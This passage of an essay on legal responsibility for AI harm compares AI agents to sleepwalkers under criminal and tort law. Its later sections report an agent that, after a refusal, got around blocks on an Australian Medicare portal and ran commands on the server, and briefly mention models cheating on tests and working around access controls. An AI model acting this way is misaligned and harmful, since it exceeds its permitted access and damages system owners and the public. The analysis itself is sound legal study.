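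Another difficulty is that people react to what they can see. An agent that apologizes warmly but checks nothing might attract more resentment, and more forgiveness, than a careful agent that writes only terse logs. If responsibility depended only on how people blame and forgive, the first agent could count as more responsible than the second.

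## Who answers for harm done by an AI system that cannot be blamed?

If an AI agent deletes someone's photographs, that person will want somebody to answer for the loss, even if nobody can sensibly blame the agent. Criminal courts have a similar problem when a sleepwalker hurts someone. They have to decide whether to release the sleepwalker, whether to restrain her in case it happens again, and whether she should have foreseen the harm.

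### The voluntary act

In December 1960, George Bratty strangled an eighteen-year-old woman in Northern Ireland. He told the police that "a sort of a blackness" had come over him, and his lawyers suggested that he had been having an epileptic seizure. The House of Lords, in *Bratty v. Attorney General of Northern Ireland* (1961), dismissed his appeal against a murder conviction. (Lawyers often date the case to 1963, when the law reports published it.)

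The law doesn't punish involuntary acts, and Lord Denning described two kinds. One is a movement that the mind doesn't control, such as a spasm. The other is something a person does without being conscious of what they are doing, such as when they are concussed or sleepwalking. Lord Morris added that if a sleepwalker did something violent, it wouldn't really be "the act of the person concerned at all".

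Denning also listed some pleas that don't work. An act isn't involuntary just because the person can't remember it or didn't foresee the consequences, nor is it involuntary if he knew what he was doing but couldn't resist the impulse.

A defendant who claims to have been asleep has to produce some evidence, usually medical. Only then must the prosecution prove beyond reasonable doubt that the act was voluntary. Bratty's only evidence was of epilepsy, which the doctors agreed would be a disease of the mind, so it supported a defense of insanity, which the jury had already rejected.

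### Acquittal with and without conditions

The law distinguishes sane from insane automatism. Someone whose automatism came from a blow to the head goes free. If it came from a "disease of the mind", the court finds her not responsible because of insanity (the wording varies by country) and can then restrain her. Denning defended the distinction on practical grounds, because a full acquittal would leave a dangerous person "at large to do it again". He therefore treated any mental disorder that had led to violence and was likely to recur as a disease of the mind.

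He also treated sleepwalking as sane automatism, which was hard to reconcile with that test. The English Court of Appeal had to choose between the two in the case of Burgess, who fell asleep at a friend's flat while they were watching a video. The friend woke to find that he had hit her on the head with a bottle. He then hit her with the video recorder and grabbed her throat. She brought him to his senses, and he called an ambulance.

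*Sleepwalking and Insanity under the M'Naghten Rules* (1991), a note in the *Journal of Criminal Law*, reports Lord Lane's reasoning in *R v Burgess*. Courts in recent cases had asked whether the cause was external, like a blow to the head, or internal. Nothing external had caused Burgess's attack. Lord Lane accepted that sleep is normal but said that violence during sleep is not, and he upheld the insanity verdict while admitting that the label seemed incongruous. The note says more bluntly that the law now counted diabetics, epileptics and sleepwalkers as insane. According to LawTeacher's *R v Burgess*, the decision was still good law in England and Wales in 2025.

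Canada moved in the same direction after acquitting Parks. Jan Luedecke admitted having sex with a woman without her consent but said he had been asleep, and the trial judge acquitted him. The Ontario Court of Appeal set aside the acquittal in *R. v. Luedecke (J.)* (2008). In a passage reprinted in the blog post *Voluntary action required in criminal law* (2008), the court accepted that people in this state can carry out "complex, apparently goal-oriented conduct" without any control over it. But Luedecke had a hereditary condition and a well-established history of similar episodes, and their triggers were very likely to recur. The medical expert's view that he had no mental disorder was largely irrelevant, because the legal category of mental disorder exists to protect the public.

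Under Canadian law, a judge has to consider whether the triggers will recur, as well as the violence. If the risk justifies a verdict of "not criminally responsible on account of mental disorder", a court or review board then assesses how dangerous the person is. She must go free without conditions unless there is evidence of a significant risk. If there is, the restrictions can include having to stay in a hospital.

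This part of the law is useful for AI because it separates blame from control. We can restrict what an AI system can do without knowing whether it is a moral agent. The question about triggers also applies easily. If an agent broke into a server after a website refused its request, the trigger was a refusal, and agents run into refusals all the time.

### The sleepwalker who knew

Suppose a woman has handled kitchen knives while sleepwalking on three occasions, and her doctor has told her to lock them away. She stays with her sister, doesn't mention this, and goes to sleep near an open kitchen. That night, while sleepwalking, she stabs her sister. She may not be to blame for what she did while asleep, but before she went to bed she knew about the danger and could easily have warned her sister.

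This is prior fault, which requires an earlier time when she was responsible for her choices, a risk she knew or should have known about, and a reasonable precaution she didn't take. Parks's case is different because, although he had sleepwalked before, there was no sign that he had ever hurt anyone while asleep, so he had little reason to hide the knives.

Courts use the same idea for other conditions. In *People v. Decina* (1956), New York's highest court upheld a charge of criminal negligence against a driver who knew he was subject to seizures and killed four children when he had one at the wheel, though it ordered a new trial because of a separate problem with a doctor's testimony. Denning reached a similar result for drunkenness in *Bratty*, where he said that a man too drunk to know what he is doing can't be guilty of murder, which requires a specific intention, but can be guilty of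 manslaughter.

King and Carruthers, who are discussing forgetting rather than sleepwalking, allow that tracing blame back in this way sometimes works, but they have two objections to it. Suppose you forget a friend's birthday, and we blame you for not putting a reminder in your calendar. But perhaps you forgot to do that too. Then we have to explain why you are to blame for the earlier forgetting, and we haven't made progress unless we eventually reach something you did knowingly.

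Their other objection is that the earlier fault is often much less serious than what we want to blame someone for. For example, forgetting your dog in a hot car is worse than deciding to bring the dog along on a hot day.

The first objection doesn't apply to the woman at her sister's house, because we can quickly trace the harm back to a choice she made while awake and informed. The second still applies, because not mentioning the knives was wrong but not as bad as a deliberate stabbing, and it would have been just as wrong if she had slept peacefully that night. The law can convict her of something less serious than murder.

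With AI, tracing can easily run into the first objection. If an agent deletes some files and the monitor doesn't stop it, the reason might be that the monitor had no rule about deletions, because an engineer didn't think of one. She might not have thought of one because nobody had told her about an earlier incident, which the person who read the report had forgotten. We might never reach anyone who knowingly took the risk. But often we would, since companies make many decisions on purpose, such as whether to give an agent access to the internet.

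### Different people hold the keys

The sleepwalker who locks the kitchen is restraining herself, but precautions against an AI agent's behavior usually fall to its developer, the company that deploys it and its user. Whichever of them knows about a danger may not be able to prevent it. A developer that has seen a model work around access controls and doesn't tell the hospital about to install it is like the woman who says nothing to her sister. The hospital could have taken precautions but didn't know it needed to.

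"Prior fault" is slightly misleading here, because the fault is the developer's rather than an earlier fault of the agent. The comparison with a known sleepwalker captures the importance of knowledge but misses that the developer and the agent are separate. The law has other models for harm done by something under a person's control.

An employer has to pay for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Forbidding the conduct doesn't always protect the employer. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver obstructed a rival's bus against his employer's express instructions, and the company was still liable because he was doing its business. This fits an AI agent that pursues its assigned task by forbidden means. But the employer's liability depends on the employee having committed a wrong, and an AI system can't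 commit one because it isn't a legal person. To use this model, a court would have to pretend that the AI agent was a person or ask whether a human would have been liable for doing the same thing.

The keeper of a *dangerous animal* can be liable for harm it does even though the animal cannot be blamed. At common law, the keeper of a tiger was liable for the harm it did even if that tiger had never hurt anyone before. The keeper of a dog was liable in this way only if he knew that the dog was dangerous, for example because it had already bitten someone. (Many places have since changed these rules by statute.) The rule for dogs is the closest to the case of the known sleepwalker, because both depend on whether someone knew about the individual's history. Treating AI agents like dogs rather than tigers would give the developer some protection before the first incident.

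However, developers shape an agent's behavior, whereas nobody designs a dog's brain, so the agent looks more like a *defective product*. A manufacturer generally has to pay for injuries caused by a defect even if it was careful. An agent that deletes the wrong files in three runs out of a hundred can be defective, since we would call a car defective if its brakes failed that often. But the defect is harder to identify than a snapped brake cable, because the agent may be working in the same way in those three runs as in the other ninety-seven.

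### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that existing ideas of responsibility can't deal with machines that learn. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. You are responsible for what a machine does only if you know enough about it and have enough control over it.
2. A learning machine's behavior depends on what it has learned, which nobody wrote down as rules and which its makers may be unable to read.
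3. So its makers and operators can't always predict or control what it does.
4. The machine isn't responsible either.
5. So sometimes nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought that giving up such machines wasn't a realistic option, so society would have to face the gap.

Deborah Johnson replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap ever arises depends on human choices, not on how complex the technology is. People decide whether to release a machine they can't predict, and they can decide in advance who will answer for it.

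Johnson is right that the gap isn't a fact of nature. The move from the second step to the third also needs more care, because "predict" could mean predicting exactly what a machine will do or predicting the sort of thing it might do. The woman with the knives can't predict whether she will get up tonight or what she will do, but she knows enough to lock the kitchen. Similarly, a developer may not know which website an agent will break into but still have good reason to think that some agents will look for a way around being refused access. Responsibility for taking precautions requires only this second kind of prediction.

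But Johnson's reply still leaves a gap in blame, because although we can decide that a company must pay for all the harm its agent does, we can't make its employees blameworthy by deciding that they are. If nobody could have foreseen a kind of accident, nobody may deserve blame for it. If somebody was slightly careless and the result was a catastrophe, that person may deserve much less blame than the victims feel someone should bear. This is King and Carruthers's second objection again.

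Parks killed someone close to him while sleepwalking, and the courts found nobody guilty. Most people can accept that, partly because he didn't choose to be a sleepwalker and gained nothing from it. A company that sells AI agents, however, chooses to run them thousands of times and profits when they work. That seems like a good reason to make it pay for the harm they cause, even when nobody there deserves blame.

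### "It acted by itself"

So far, lawmakers and at least one tribunal have tended to reject the idea that a system's independence frees its owner from responsibility.

After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, stated elsewhere on the website, didn't allow this, and Air Canada refused to refund him. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part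 of the website and that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and he ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Although the Air Canada case is famous, it was a small claim before a tribunal whose decisions don't bind the courts, and Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what sort of chatbot it used. A chatbot that gives wrong information about fares is also very different from an agent that does something nobody asked for.

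California's AB 316, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 1, 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone. It bars them from arguing in their defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm". They may still present other defenses, including evidence that they didn't cause the harm, that it wasn't foreseeable, or that someone else was partly at fault. A plaintiff therefore still has to win the case on ordinary grounds, and no one is automatically liable.

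The European Union's new Product Liability Directive doesn't require an injured person to show that anyone was careless. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

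Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made it impossible to discover the defect, although member states can restrict this defense.

Under these legal texts, pleading that the system acted by itself is little or no defence, but pleading that nobody could have known may still succeed. Liability therefore depends a good deal on what developers know about their systems and when they learn it.

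### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, while evaluating an unreleased model, OpenAI set an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent was blocked but "found a way around those blocks".

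OpenAI gave a more technical description. According to an email from its security team, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the model had found a way to make the server run commands sent through the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. The agent doesn't sound like a sleepwalker fumbling with a door, but we can't tell whether it registered that it was somewhere it shouldn't be, because these accounts describe what it did and not what it wrote while doing it.

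The documents that the Australian government released in November make it possible to follow who knew what (dates are Australian):

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaches the portal. |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally, after a review of past runs. |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. |
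| September 11 | Services Australia's security team finds the email during a daily check. |
| September 15 | The team confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline. |
| September 19 | The offices of the prime minister and other ministers learn of the breach. |

On October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney, "We should have handled our responsibilities better. We are sorry." He also called the company's response "not good enough", according to The Straits Times's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent the email.

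To blame anyone for the breach, we have to trace it back to some earlier decision about how to run the agent, but we can blame people for the delay directly. People at OpenAI knew by August 12 that a government server had a security hole, and for the next 29 days they didn't tell the people who could close it. Services Australia then took more than five days to close it after the email arrived, but OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. Similarly, a sleepwalker who wakes, finds that she has broken her neighbor's lock, and waits a month to mention it is to blame for waiting, whether or not she is to blame for breaking the lock.

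Kwon's explanation has some merit, because a company that reports every suspicion will raise many false alarms. But Services Australia could have investigated with incomplete information, and Kwon conceded that it is "better to inform even with partial information".

### When is a developer on notice?

Responsibility for the breach itself depends on what OpenAI should have expected in June. By then METR had reported that models cheat on tests, but tampering with a test is different from breaking into a stranger's server. The attack on Hugging Face, which made the danger of break-ins obvious, came a few weeks later. OpenAI in June was a bit like someone who has moved furniture in her sleep but never left the house.
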